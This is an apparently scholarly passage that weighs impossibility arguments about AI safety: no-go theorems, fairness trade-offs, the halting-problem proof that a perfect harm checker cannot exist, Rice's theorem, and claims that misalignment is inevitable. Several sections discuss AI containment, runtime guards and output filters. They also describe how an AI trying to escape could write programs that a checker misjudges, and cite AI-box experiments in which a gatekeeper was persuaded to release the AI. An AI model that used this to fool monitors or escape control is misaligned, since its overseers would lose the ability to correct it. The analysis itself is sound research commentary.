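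A question passes this test if people could recognise an answer, even if they don't know how to find one. Mathematicians could have recognised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis long before Levent Alpöge released one in November 2026. "Does anybody really understand this neural network?" fails, because people have not agreed on what real understanding requires, and a doubter can respond to any explanation by asking for a deeper one. "Can an engineer predict which of these thousand requests the network will refuse, with at most ten mistakes?" passes, because it sets a standard for the answer. A vague question can often be split into several smaller ones like this, some of which people can answer and some of which they can't.

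### Scope

Many impossibility theorems, including Rice's, show that no single method handles every case, so each case might still have a method that handles it. To conclude that no method handles a particular system, an author has to show something about that system.

A similar confusion arises between knowing that some things have a property and knowing which ones do. Rescher gives the example of a new speed limit. Everyone can know that it has saved lives without anyone ever being able to find out whose. Similarly, an inspector might know that about ten of a thousand machines are faulty without being able to identify any of them. An argument that nobody can identify the faulty machines would therefore not show that nobody can estimate their number.

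Engineers who cannot check one design can build a different one, whereas Comte's astronomers had to take the stars as they found them. Cuffaro (2015) makes a related point in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* about Bell's theorem and similar results, which restrict theories of the world in which distant events do not influence one another. Cuffaro argues that some of these results do not rule out building an ordinary, non-quantum system that reproduces the quantum statistics. For instance, someone who simulates the experiment on a computer can let the two simulated halves exchange messages.

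A claim about what people could ever build has to cover every design worth building. A counterexample must also be worth building, because a program that does nothing doesn't answer someone who doubts that a *useful* system can be safe.

### Derivation

Physicists call a theorem that seems to rule something out a no-go theorem. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines it as a formal argument that certain assumptions are jointly incompatible with some of a theory's predictions, so that at least one assumption must be given up. Similarly, if three premises together contradict a goal, giving up any one of the premises resolves the contradiction just as giving up the goal does.

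Dardashti (2021) argues in *No-Go Theorems* that physicists have often given up the goal too early, because a theorem usually depends not only on its stated assumptions but also on the framework used to pose the problem and the mathematics used to represent the assumptions. His main example is a theorem about two kinds of symmetry that Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved in 1967. External symmetries involve space and time. For example, an experiment gives the same result if someone moves the whole apparatus elsewhere. Internal symmetries relate different types of particle to one another. Many physicists had hoped to merge the two kinds into one larger symmetry, but Coleman and Mandula proved from five stated conditions that they can coexist but not mix. Most research on merging them then stopped.

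Between 1971 and 1974 three groups found theories that do mix them, now called supersymmetric. The groups had other aims, and their original papers did not mention the theorem. The proof had represented symmetries with a mathematical structure called a Lie algebra, a choice not listed among the five conditions. The new theories used a more general structure, the graded Lie algebra, which mathematicians had introduced in the 1950s. The theorem had seemed to show that no such theory could exist, so finding these theories overturned that conclusion whether or not nature is supersymmetric.

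Hidden premises are even easier to miss in arguments made in ordinary language. For example, the argument "nobody can predict exactly what this system will do, so nobody can know that it is safe" assumes that knowing a system is safe requires predicting exactly what it will do. Ruling out an outcome does not always require exact prediction. We know that two dice will not total thirteen even though we cannot predict their total. Anyone who makes the argument therefore needs to show why knowing that a system is safe does require exact prediction.

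### Fit

A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but not whether the premises describe the system the reader cares about. Dardashti points out that some premises of a theorem can have much stronger support than others. Conservation of energy rests on an enormous body of evidence, whereas other premises are there only because the proof needs them. Coleman and Mandula described one of their conditions as "both technical and ugly" and hoped that a more competent analyst would remove it.

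Two experts can accept the same proof and draw opposite conclusions from it, because a theorem doesn't determine which premise to drop. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) recommends treating the premises as adjustable. One of its examples is Kenneth Arrow's theorem on combining voters' rankings. Researchers responded to it by exploring many ways of changing its conditions, and the study of voting continued. Anyone who avoids a theorem's conclusion by changing a premise still has to show that people want the resulting system.

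Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems in physics are, at first, better guides to what to try next than reasons to stop. He contrasts them with impossibility results in mathematics, where people rarely disagree about what a theorem implies. He supports his conclusion with several theorems that physicists later circumvented, including von Neumann's. In 1981, for example, Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that a computer cannot simulate neutrinos on a lattice, a grid of points that stands in for continuous space. In 1992 David Kaplan got round their result by adding a dimension to the grid. Dardashti selected cases of failure, so they do not show how often no-go theorems fail.

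Many arguments about AI combine a mathematical theorem, which will stand, with premises about real systems, which can turn out to be false, as the physicists' premises did. The premises are the part most likely to be wrong, so checking only the theorem is not enough.

Anyone who argues that observation can never settle a question has to consider every kind of observation. Comte's mistake was to overlook the information in starlight. Evidence about an AI system may include its internal workings and training record as well as its answers.

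### Slack

Many theorems rule out an exact result but allow a slightly inexact one. How much this matters depends on the numbers, as a well-known theorem about fairness shows.

Some American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that one such program, COMPAS, had labelled Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings could be correct, and that the disparity ProPublica found followed from the equal reliability, given how often members of each group reoffended. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants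 reoffended.

Four quantities are involved. The base rate is the share of a group that reoffends. Precision is the share of the people flagged as high-risk who do reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag, and the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. If *p* is the base rate, then

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate).

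The equation holds for any program because it is derived only from counts of people. In an example with two groups of 1,000 people, the base rate of reoffending is 50 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B, and the program has a precision of 80 per cent and a miss rate of 20 per cent in both. In group A it correctly flags 400 of the 500 reoffenders. These must be 80 per cent of everyone it flags, so it also flags 100 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 20 per cent. By the same calculation, in group B it correctly flags 240 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 60 of the 700 others, a false positive rate of 8.6 per cent. People who do not reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

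Better software cannot equalise all three measures as long as the base rates differ and the predictions are imperfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for programs that give each person a probability instead of a label. Their three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The result also applies to human judges.

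Exact equality is a demanding standard, however. The next table shows what happens to groups A and B when someone relaxes it.

| Requirement | Precision (A, B) | Miss rate (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal precision and equal miss rate | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 8.6% |
| Equal miss rate, nearly equal false positive rate | 85%, 70% | 20%, 20% | 14.1%, 14.7% |
| No gap larger than five points | 85%, 80% | 25%, 20% | 13.2%, 8.6% |

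Letting precision differ brings the false positive rates together but is unfair in another way, because a high-risk label is now wrong for 15 per cent of the flagged people in group A and 30 per cent in group B. Spreading the difference over all three measures keeps every gap within five points. The theorem does not settle whether five points is acceptable, which is a question for the people who use the program and the people it labels.

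Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of relaxation systematically in *The Possibility of Fairness*. With a tolerance of five points, they found that many combinations of error rates satisfy all three conditions, as long as the base rates differ by less than about 20 points. They then searched 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets for a selection of people that met the conditions without loss of precision, and often found one. They found none for one Ukrainian school exam, with base rates of about 4 per cent for female students and 11 per cent for male students. For a diabetes dataset with base rates of 90 and 45 per cent, they found one only when the program selected between 5 and 10 per cent of the people. The search used the true outcomes, so a program that has to predict them might not find a fair selection even where one exists.

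Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved a limit on how far relaxing the conditions can help. If their conditions hold approximately, the base rates must be approximately equal or prediction approximately perfect, and the smaller the tolerance, the closer the approximation must be. In the example, with precision near 80 per cent, a miss rate near 20 per cent and a tolerance of only one point on each, the false positive rates would still be about ten points apart. The impossibility therefore still applies to a program of this quality if the user needs a tolerance of one point, but not if the user can accept five.

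Later work has both extended and restricted the theorem. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that passing a finite checklist of fairness criteria never certifies fairness. Each criterion compares an average across the two groups, and groups that match on every listed average can still differ on another. The paper also shows that adding well-chosen criteria shrinks the worst remaining difference, and that approximate fairness is achievable where exact fairness is not. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains why an impossibility result need not carry over to a different class of problems, in this case from yes-or-no outcomes to predictions of a quantity such as income. It also identifies conditions under which similar trade-offs return.

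Applying the slack test therefore means choosing a tolerance, or a class of systems, and checking whether the argument still holds. Dismissing the theorem because nothing is perfect is no better than concluding from it that nothing can be done. The right tolerance depends on how much harm an error would do. A five-point gap might be acceptable in a program that offers students extra tutoring but unacceptable in one that helps decide who goes to prison.

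### Permanence

Rescher distinguishes facts that nobody happens to know from facts that nobody can know. Nobody knows what Julius Caesar had for breakfast on the day of his murder, but somebody could have written it down, and the record might still be found. Facts can be unknowable for different reasons, and some of those reasons are more lasting than others.

Logical obstacles are the most durable. Suppose it is raining and nobody knows it. Nobody could know that whole statement, because anyone who did would know it was raining, which would make the second half false. This argument, which goes back to the logicians Alonzo Church and Frederic Fitch, shows that if there are any unknown truths, some truths are unknowable. But anyone can still find out whether it is raining by looking out of the window, so a logical obstacle can be permanent and still leave the question people care about open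 to investigation.

Physical law can also make a fact unknowable. Rescher's examples include the moment at which a particular unstable atom will decay. This kind of obstacle is as permanent as the law behind it. Missing concepts are a much weaker obstacle. In another of Rescher's examples, Caesar could not have known that his sword contained tungsten because nobody yet had the concept of tungsten. No physical law prevented the discovery, and a later chemist with the sword could have made it.

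An argument from present concepts can fail quickly. Raleigh repeats computer scientist Stuart Russell's story about Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time. In September 1933, Rutherford publicly dismissed the idea of getting power from the transformation of atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in a newspaper the next day, went for a walk, and thought of the neutron chain reaction.

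Raleigh discusses a thesis he finds in the philosopher C. S. Peirce and in Rescher, that nobody can ever be sure a specific scientific question will never be answered. Future science will use concepts nobody has yet imagined, so nobody can now survey everything it might explain. Raleigh considers this at least a fairly good reason to accept the thesis. He limits the thesis to empirical questions, so it gives no ground for doubting a theorem in mathematics. It is also less convincing against a claim that rests on a well-tested law than against one that rests on what people can currently imagine, although laws can change too.

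Rescher added that science can never settle whether there are any such unanswerable questions. Raleigh argues that nobody could know this. Let *Q* be the question "Is there a specific empirical question that nobody will ever answer?" Anyone who knew that nobody will ever answer *Q* would know of such a question, namely *Q* itself. They would then know that the answer to *Q* is yes, so *Q* would have been answered. So nobody can know that *Q* is unanswerable, even if it is. The argument assumes that *Q* is a genuine empirical question, which Raleigh admits is not a trivial assumption.

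An obstacle can matter without being permanent. A question that will take two hundred years to answer is still answerable, but that is of little help to someone who must make a decision that depends on it this decade. People who argue for permanent limits often have such a decision in mind, and the claim that nobody will know in time may be easier to support and enough for their purpose.

### Proving too much

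An argument proves too much if it would also rule out something people already do. Before applying any of the six tests, a reader can quickly check for this by replacing the AI system in the argument with something familiar and seeing whether the reasoning still holds.

One argument is that an AI system will meet situations in which it hasn't been tested, so nobody can have good reason to trust it. A new bridge will also carry untested combinations of traffic and wind, but engineers still have good reason to trust it because they can use mechanics to calculate how it will behave under those loads. The argument as it stands must therefore contain a mistake, even if the reader cannot yet say where.

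A defender of the claim may reply that nobody has a theory of neural networks comparable to mechanics. That is reasonable, but it changes the argument. The check has exposed a premise the claim depends on, the absence of such a theory, and a reader can ask whether that absence is real and whether it is permanent.

The check can also mislead. If an argument concludes only that nobody can have an *absolute* guarantee, the comparison with bridges doesn't refute it, because bridges have no absolute guarantee either. The comparison does show that the conclusion is weaker than it sounded. The check also fails when bridges lack the feature the argument relies on. For example, an argument about agents that resist correction isn't weakened by being false of bridges, because bridges don't resist correction.

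### Who has to prove what

Nobody has proved or disproved that people can keep advanced AI safe indefinitely. Each side in the dispute sometimes treats the other's lack of proof as support for its own view.

Some sceptics argue that impossibility should be the default assumption. They say that most engineering problems anyone could specify have no solution, because it is easy to write down a set of requirements that no design can meet. They add that people overlook this because they hear mostly about the problems that engineers solved. On this view, the claim that advanced AI can be made safe starts out very unlikely.

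The point about selective memory is fair, but the odds are not well defined. There are infinitely many possible specifications, and "most" has no meaning until someone chooses a way to count them. Countless variations on a one-kilogram bridge across an ocean are impossible, but loosening the requirements produces countless possible bridges. Engineers also choose problems they have some reason to think they can solve, rather than picking them at random, and they revise the requirements when they fail. In 1900 the same reasoning would have counted against powered flight, although birds and gliders were much better evidence than the proportion of imaginable machines that work.

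The sceptics are right that the lack of an impossibility proof is not evidence that a solution exists. Engineering's past successes do not guarantee success here, just as the successes of mathematics did not guarantee that Hilbert's programme would succeed. Someone who asserts that a problem has a solution needs evidence too, such as a working example or a method for constructing one. Someone who claims neither that the problem can be solved nor that it can't can reasonably leave the question open.

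A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to show that it is safe enough, and a regulator can refuse permission without proving that no safe medicine could exist. If society makes decisions about particular AI systems in the same way, refuting an unresolvability claim would not help a developer, because it would still have to provide evidence about its own system. A valid impossibility theorem would not automatically decide the matter against the developer either. The developer could argue that its system does not satisfy the theorem's premises, and the regulator would have to check.

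## The argument that no program can decide which AIs are safe

A short proof in computer science shows that nobody can write a perfect checker for harmful programs. Alfonseca, Cebrian and four colleagues released it as a preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), and later published a revised version in a journal under the same title (2021). They presented it as a result about superintelligence, meaning an agent far more intelligent than the cleverest people, but other writers apply it more widely. Großmann, for example, cites it to argue that monitoring an AI system cannot reliably detect harm.

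The journal version begins with a best case in which engineers have sealed a superintelligence inside a computer so well that it cannot hurt anyone, and experts may test it before deciding whether to let it out. Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether the experts could ever verify that it is harmless.

### A program that does harm only if another program stops

Alfonseca and colleagues consider a hypothetical tool called Harm. It takes a program *R* and its input data *D*, which may be as detailed as the state of the world. Harm always finishes, and it returns "true" if running *R* on *D* would harm people and "false" otherwise. A second tool, Control, blocks the run if Harm returns "true" and allows it otherwise. They assume that someone has defined harm precisely enough to program, so the proof does not depend on human values being vague.

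The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Let *T* be any Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited memory tape, and let *I* be any input to it. Alfonseca and colleagues describe a program called HaltHarm, which runs *T* on *I* and, if that computation ends, calls a routine named HarmHumans, which injures people and then finishes. Running *T* hurts nobody, because the computation has no connection to the outside world, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if *T* stops on *I*.

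Anyone who had the Harm tool could apply it to HaltHarm. The answer "true" would mean that *T* stops on *I*, and "false" would mean that it never does. This would work for every *T* and *I*, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so nobody can build Harm.

For example, let *T* be a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one. The theorem is that the cube of a positive whole number is never the sum of two other such cubes, and that the same holds for every higher power. HaltHarm then does harm only if the theorem is false. Before Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994, determining for certain whether this program was dangerous would have meant settling a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 300 years. Because of his proof, we now know that the program is harmless. Questions of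 this kind can therefore sometimes be answered, although Alfonseca and colleagues rule out a single tool that answers all of them.

### What the step to superintelligence assumes

The proof so far does not involve intelligence. To connect the two, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program given a description of it. They also assume that the superintelligent machine's data can include any input to a universal Turing machine, and that it has at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that nobody can compute whether such a superintelligent machine is safe to run.

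It is reasonable to assume that a superintelligence would be a universal machine if one ignores the limits of memory. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber who strictly follows instructions is in effect a universal machine. A superintelligence could presumably do the same. But no physical computer has unlimited memory, and a limit on memory or running time changes what is decidable.

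Even with unlimited memory, the conclusion does not follow from the assumptions as stated. Suppose a machine runs any program a visitor types in and displays the result. Its software also contains a routine that would start a fire, but nothing in the software calls that routine, and visitors' programs cannot reach it. The machine is universal and has a harmful operation, yet an inspector can tell that it will never start a fire. HaltHarm is different because it makes the harm depend on how an arbitrary computation turns out. To reach their conclusion, Alfonseca and colleagues would need to show that a superintelligence must work like HaltHarm, but they show only that it could.

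They also argue that a harm checker has to simulate the program it is checking. The proof does not need this claim, which is not true in general. The inspector in the example did not have to run any of the visitors' programs.

The theorem uses a demanding definition of containment, under which a control strategy must block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. Without the second requirement, containment would be trivial, since an operator could refuse to run anything. A conservative checker, which blocks some harmless programs to be sure of catching the harmful ones, does not meet the definition, so the theorem does not rule it out.

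The result is also about predicting harm before a program runs, though Großmann describes it as showing that nobody can decide *at runtime* whether an action will cause harm. Suppose a guard watches HaltHarm and cuts the power if it tries to call HarmHumans. The guard can wait without knowing whether *T* will stop, because if it never does, HarmHumans is never called and nobody is hurt. Real guards have a harder task, because dangerous actions aren't labeled, and an action such as sending a program to another computer may raise the original problem again. The result doesn't cover these difficulties, so any claim based on them needs a separate argument.

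The journal version keeps the preprint's title but is more cautious. The 2016 preprint calls containment impossible in principle, whereas the 2021 article says this only of "total containment". The article also says that researchers have made progress on similar problems by accepting approximate solutions. At best, it says, a checker's error rate could be made as small as one likes but never zero. Both versions note that people run billions of programs on connected machines without any formal guarantee, and the article adds that people are nevertheless confident, for practical purposes, that these programs are not the troublesome cases. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they say computability theory cannot settle this.

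Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the "busy beaver", the Turing machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all those with a given number of internal states. When they wrote, nobody knew the answer for five states, because about forty machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved it. They thought it reasonable to assume that inspecting a superintelligence would be harder than analysing such small machines. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, resolved all the remaining five-state machines with a computer-checked proof. It used methods designed for the five-state case, even though no method works for every number of states.

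### Particular programs and arbitrary ones

The journal article received a lot of press coverage, and some reports took it to mean that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply points out that this reading would imply that governments and universities should stop funding much of the research on AI safety and on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software.

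CSER's main objection is that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, but engineers want to know about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is completely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

This objection is right about most programs, but HaltHarm is itself a single program whose text stays the same while its data vary. Whether a program will do harm on a given input can therefore be undecidable even for one fixed program, if it accepts unlimited data. A general-purpose AI system also accepts an enormous variety of inputs, so pointing out that it is one system is not enough to answer Alfonseca and colleagues.

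CSER's second objection, which does answer them, is that developers could build an AI system that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a machine that ran any program, however pointless, would hardly deserve to be called superintelligent. Turing's clerk could work through any program, but he chooses his tasks for reasons, and knowing those reasons helps others predict what he will do. CSER concedes that humans are still hard to predict, and that complex software can have unintended consequences, which it considers a great potential source of risk. It denies only that computability theory makes such consequences unpredictable in principle.

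CSER says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. This is a little too reassuring. It may be true of human programmers, but a training process automatically adjusts the billions of numbers inside a neural network, and no engineer can give a reason for each one. Such networks are hard to predict because we lack a good theory of them, not because of the halting problem.

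### A checker for programs that add

The reduction also works if we replace HarmHumans with a harmless task. A perfect detector of programs that add two numbers would solve the halting problem, as would a perfect detector of programs that compute squares, so nobody can write either one.

Undecidability does not show that nobody can know whether an AI system is safe. The same argument would imply that nobody can know whether a pocket calculator adds correctly, but people do know this, and for simple adding circuits they can prove it.

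A defender could answer that a calculator has a simple design that an engineer can follow from the keys to the display, while a large neural network does not. This is a good reason to worry about neural networks, but it is a claim about present knowledge of one kind of machine and doesn't depend on the halting problem. The comparison with calculators doesn't refute the theorem either. No program can identify all and only the programs that add, but nobody finds this alarming because nobody has ever needed such a program.

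### Whether Rice's theorem covers safety

Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, by which no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. They apply it to harm and superintelligence, and infer that people may not even know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) objects that many of the qualities people want in a machine are not the kind of property the theorem covers.

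Fox distinguishes semantic traits from syntactic ones. A trait is semantic if it depends only on a machine's inputs and outputs, so that two machines computing the same function either both have it or both lack it. All other traits are syntactic, including the number of a machine's internal states and the time it takes to answer. Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits.

Fox then argues that intelligence is probably syntactic. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, even if its answers were the same. Morality may also depend on speed, because a program that reaches the right decision too late has not acted well. Fox gives the example of a driverless bus carrying twenty schoolchildren that has less than a second to avoid going over a cliff.

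Containment is the most important case here. Fox requires a contained machine to keep dangerous information out of both its output and its intermediate steps. Two machines might compute the same function, but one might write a secret in its memory and then erase it. Anyone watching the memory could read the secret, so only the other machine is contained. Containment in this sense is syntactic, so Rice's theorem alone does not show that it is undecidable.

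This is correct, but less reassuring than it might appear. Fox agrees that containment is undecidable if one defines harm by outputs alone, as Alfonseca and colleagues do. A syntactic trait can also be undecidable. One example is the trait of being harmless and having an even number of states. Anyone can make a program's number of states even by adding a useless one, so a perfect checker for this trait would give a perfect checker for harmlessness.

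One can adapt the original reduction to Fox's definition without Rice's theorem. Suppose a program runs *T* on *I* and then outputs the secret stored in its memory. If running *T* reveals nothing, the program leaks the secret exactly when *T* stops, so a perfect checker for leaks would solve the halting problem. Containment in Fox's sense therefore also looks undecidable, unless merely running an arbitrary computation counts as a leak.

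Fox himself suspects that containment is undecidable, but for a different reason. He cites experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing an AI confined to a text channel, persuaded a human gatekeeper to release him in three of five cases. These experiments suggest that people are unreliable gatekeepers, but they are not evidence about what an algorithm can decide.

### Building from proven parts

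Melo and colleagues accept the undecidability result but draw a different lesson from it. They prove that no verifier can decide, for an arbitrary model, whether a given judge function approves the model's output for every input. Their informal proof uses a model that, like the program Contrary, runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict.

They propose that developers build models from parts proven to have the desired property, using only operations that preserve it, instead of trying to verify arbitrary models after training. The list of steps used to build each model is then its proof.

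Their worked example concerns halting. One layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple functions, so it always finishes. The whole network has a finite number of layers, so it always finishes too. Another of their examples is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. During training it may learn to produce numbers below 0 or above 1, but a final step that forces every result to be between 0 and 1 guarantees a valid probability. The proof depends only on that final step, however complicated the rest of the network is.

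Both examples are much simpler than alignment, however. Melo and colleagues do not provide basic parts that are provably honest or considerate, or operations that preserve these qualities, and they leave the application to language models for later work. Großmann gives some reason to expect difficulty, arguing that alignment generally does not carry over from parts to wholes, since individually aligned systems can form harmful groups. The theorem about proven parts is still valid, but applying it to alignment would require finding such parts.

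Their other construction, a filter that replaces every output the judge rejects, requires less, but it takes extra computing time and can make the model less useful. It also relies on their definition of a judge, which requires every input to have at least one acceptable output. A chatbot can usually decline to answer, but a car travelling at speed may have no safe default.

Both the model and the judge must also be guaranteed to finish, because a filter cannot assess an output that never arrives. A language model writes text piece by piece until it produces a marker that ends the text, and nothing in the model guarantees that it ever will. Operators therefore stop it after a fixed number of pieces. An AI agent reintroduces the problem because it calls the model repeatedly until its output marks the task as complete. The judge then approves each output separately without assessing their combined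 effect, so it can approve ten emails that each look harmless but together carry out a fraud.

Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole agent to stop. They also suggest giving the agent a goal of the form

*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*),

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and *C*(*t*) is a cost that rises with the running time *t* until it exceeds any possible reward. An agent that maximises *U* will eventually prefer to stop. But this works only if the agent really does pursue the goal it was given, which is the inner alignment problem that the method was meant to help solve. A counter outside the agent's reach does not depend on what the agent wants.

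Melo and colleagues say that a guarantee of halting does not make a system aligned but does make its alignment decidable. This is true only if the inputs are also limited in length, as they are in the networks Melo and colleagues discuss. Without that limit, a program could take any number *n*, run *T* on *I* for *n* steps, and print an insult if *T* has stopped by then and a greeting if it has not. The program finishes for every *n*, but whether it ever prints an insult depends on whether *T* ever stops. The filter does not need a limit on input length, because it deals with one input at a time.

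### From incompleteness to inevitable misalignment

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues draw the most ambitious conclusion. In a paper published in PNAS Nexus in April 2026, they claim to have proved that misalignment is inevitable, and they recommend making use of it by letting many different AI agents compete. A preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), explains the reasoning, which the table separates into steps.

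| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable | Proved by Gödel |
| An AI with general intelligence must be able to run any program | Assumed |
| Such an AI will come across unprovable statements and have to rely on rules of thumb or outside data | Not proved |
| Its behaviour will then be unpredictable | Not proved |
| Any system of constraints placed on it is also incomplete, so no stack of controls can guarantee alignment | The first half is true of constraints stated in a formal system with enough arithmetic, but the second half does not follow |
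| Misalignment is therefore inevitable | Does not follow |

Some statements are unprovable, but that does not mean an AI system will ever have to act on one. A chatbot asked whether the continuum hypothesis is true can reply that it cannot be proved or disproved from the standard axioms. Rules of thumb also do not make a system unpredictable in principle. A chess program uses them because it cannot examine every possible game, but someone with an identical copy and the same settings can find out exactly what it will play.

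The step from unpredictability to misalignment is the weakest part of the argument. Most people who lose to a chess program could not have predicted its moves, but they could be certain that every move would be legal, because the program chooses only from legal moves. Gödel's theorem implies that some statements about a powerful system are unprovable, but not that "this system never makes an illegal move" is one of them.

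Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that some systems escape incompleteness, such as those restricted to arithmetic without multiplication, but they consider these too weak for general intelligence. This confuses the mathematics a system can do with the mathematics needed to prove something about it. The cat-recognising network shows that a simple proof can establish a fact about a very complicated system. Whether incompleteness is an obstacle depends on how much mathematics the safety property requires, and a capable system can have some simple properties.

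The preprint also presents an argument based on the halting problem. It defines an agent as convergent if its output for every input settles as the agent continues to learn. It then describes an agent that simulates a Turing machine and keeps changing its output until the machine halts, after which its output is constant. Anyone who could decide whether this agent converges could solve the halting problem. The argument soundly shows that no program can decide convergence for all possible agents.

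The preprint then extends the result to "any LLM AI agent", where LLM stands for large language model. This does not follow, because most agents were not built to imitate arbitrary Turing machines. Convergence is also different from alignment, since an agent might settle permanently on harmful advice or alternate forever between two polite greetings. The published paper says that its supplement contains a formal proof that controllability and convergence are undecidable, and concludes that nobody can force an AI system to be aligned. But an undecidability proof shows only that no procedure can classify every agent correctly, so it may still be possible to control a particular one.

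The preprint also states that steering an AI's behaviour is impossible for the same reason. If that were true, the proposed remedy would fail too, because it relies on people and friendly AI agents to steer the other agents.

A calculation in support of the remedy also has a gap. According to the preprint, the probability that all the agents turn harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows, which is true if they fail independently. If ten agents each have a 10 per cent chance of turning harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is about 65 per cent. One may be enough to cause a disaster, so the remedy depends on the others being able to stop it.

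### The debates between models

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested their proposal by having language models debate ten ethical questions, including whether to ban factory farming and whether to restrict free speech to combat misinformation. One set of debates used models they class as proprietary, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Llama, although Meta publishes Llama's weights. A human expert in AI ethics joined these debates to provoke the models. The other set used open models, two of which, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, were told to be contrary or extreme. The models took turns, and a debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row. The debates produced 1,029 comments.

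The researchers scored how stable the speaker's opinion was in each comment by combining changes in meaning, emotional tone and textual complexity. They counted a sharp fall in the score as a change of opinion, and attributed the change to a provocateur if it followed the provocateur's comments closely enough in time and content.

The proprietary models rarely changed their opinions and stayed largely positive in tone. Grouped by meaning, their comments formed at most five clusters on any measure of the debate's progress, compared with more than twelve for the open models, which changed their opinions often. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that the companies' safeguards keep proprietary models stable but make them harder to redirect if they turn out to be misaligned. They see the open models' diversity as a source of resilience.

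The comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to the models being open, because the open models faced two artificial provocateurs and the proprietary ones faced a single human. According to the preprint, this probably explains some of the greater variety. The measure of opinion is also indirect, since a model can change its tone and vocabulary without changing its view.

More importantly, the agents only talked. None could cause damage or had to prevent another from causing it, so the debates did not test whether diversity makes a disaster less likely. They could not test the impossibility claim either, because no finite number of comments could show that a question is undecidable. If anything, the steadiness of the proprietary models suggests that developers can shape a model's behaviour to some extent, at least in conversation.

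### The six tests applied

The harm theorem passes the fixed-question test because it assumes an exact definition of harm and the answer must be yes or no. The inevitability claim does less well because Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues define convergence exactly but draw a conclusion about alignment with human values, for which they give no comparable definition.

The proof that no perfect harm checker exists has no errors in its derivation. The argument that a superintelligence must be an undecidable case depends on an unstated premise that the superintelligence would let arbitrary computations determine whether it does harm. The argument that incompleteness makes misalignment inevitable fails at several steps.

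The premises require unlimited memory, which real systems don't have. They fit real systems better in another respect, because modern AI agents write and run their own programs, and some can change themselves. The conclusion is also considerably weaker under the slack test, because Alfonseca and colleagues allow for a checker with a very small error rate, and their theorem does not rule out one that sometimes rejects safe programs.

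The theorem's limit is very likely permanent. A more intelligent AI could not be the perfect checker, because it would be a program too. Fox gives a reason to think no other device could be either. As far as physicists know, an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process, including a quantum computer. If so, no machine can compute what a Turing machine cannot. This is a hypothesis about nature rather than a theorem, but it is well supported and nobody has a serious counterexample.

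The broad conclusion fails because the theorem concerns one procedure that must be right about every program and input, while most claims about AI concern a particular system or the systems that people choose to build. Whether the theorem matters in practice depends on who chooses the programs. If engineers design a system so that they can prove things about it, they can avoid the hard cases. If a training process produces the system, nobody has deliberately avoided the hard cases, though nobody has shown that training tends to produce them. The theorem is most relevant when a checker must classify programs from an opponent who knows how the checker works, because the opponent can write a program that it gets wrong. An AI system trying to escape might be such an opponent if it could write its own code. The checker's owner could respond by refusing any program that arrives without a proof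 of safety, though this would also exclude some safe programs.

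## What changes when machines are finite and checkers may be cautious

The proof that nobody can build a perfect harm checker assumes computers with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* possible states. Within 2^*m* steps, a program running on it without outside input must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same steps forever. An inspector who watched it for 2^*m* steps would know whether it would ever do something forbidden. The question is therefore decidable, but with even one kilobyte of memory, the inspector might have to watch for about 10²⁴⁶⁶ steps.

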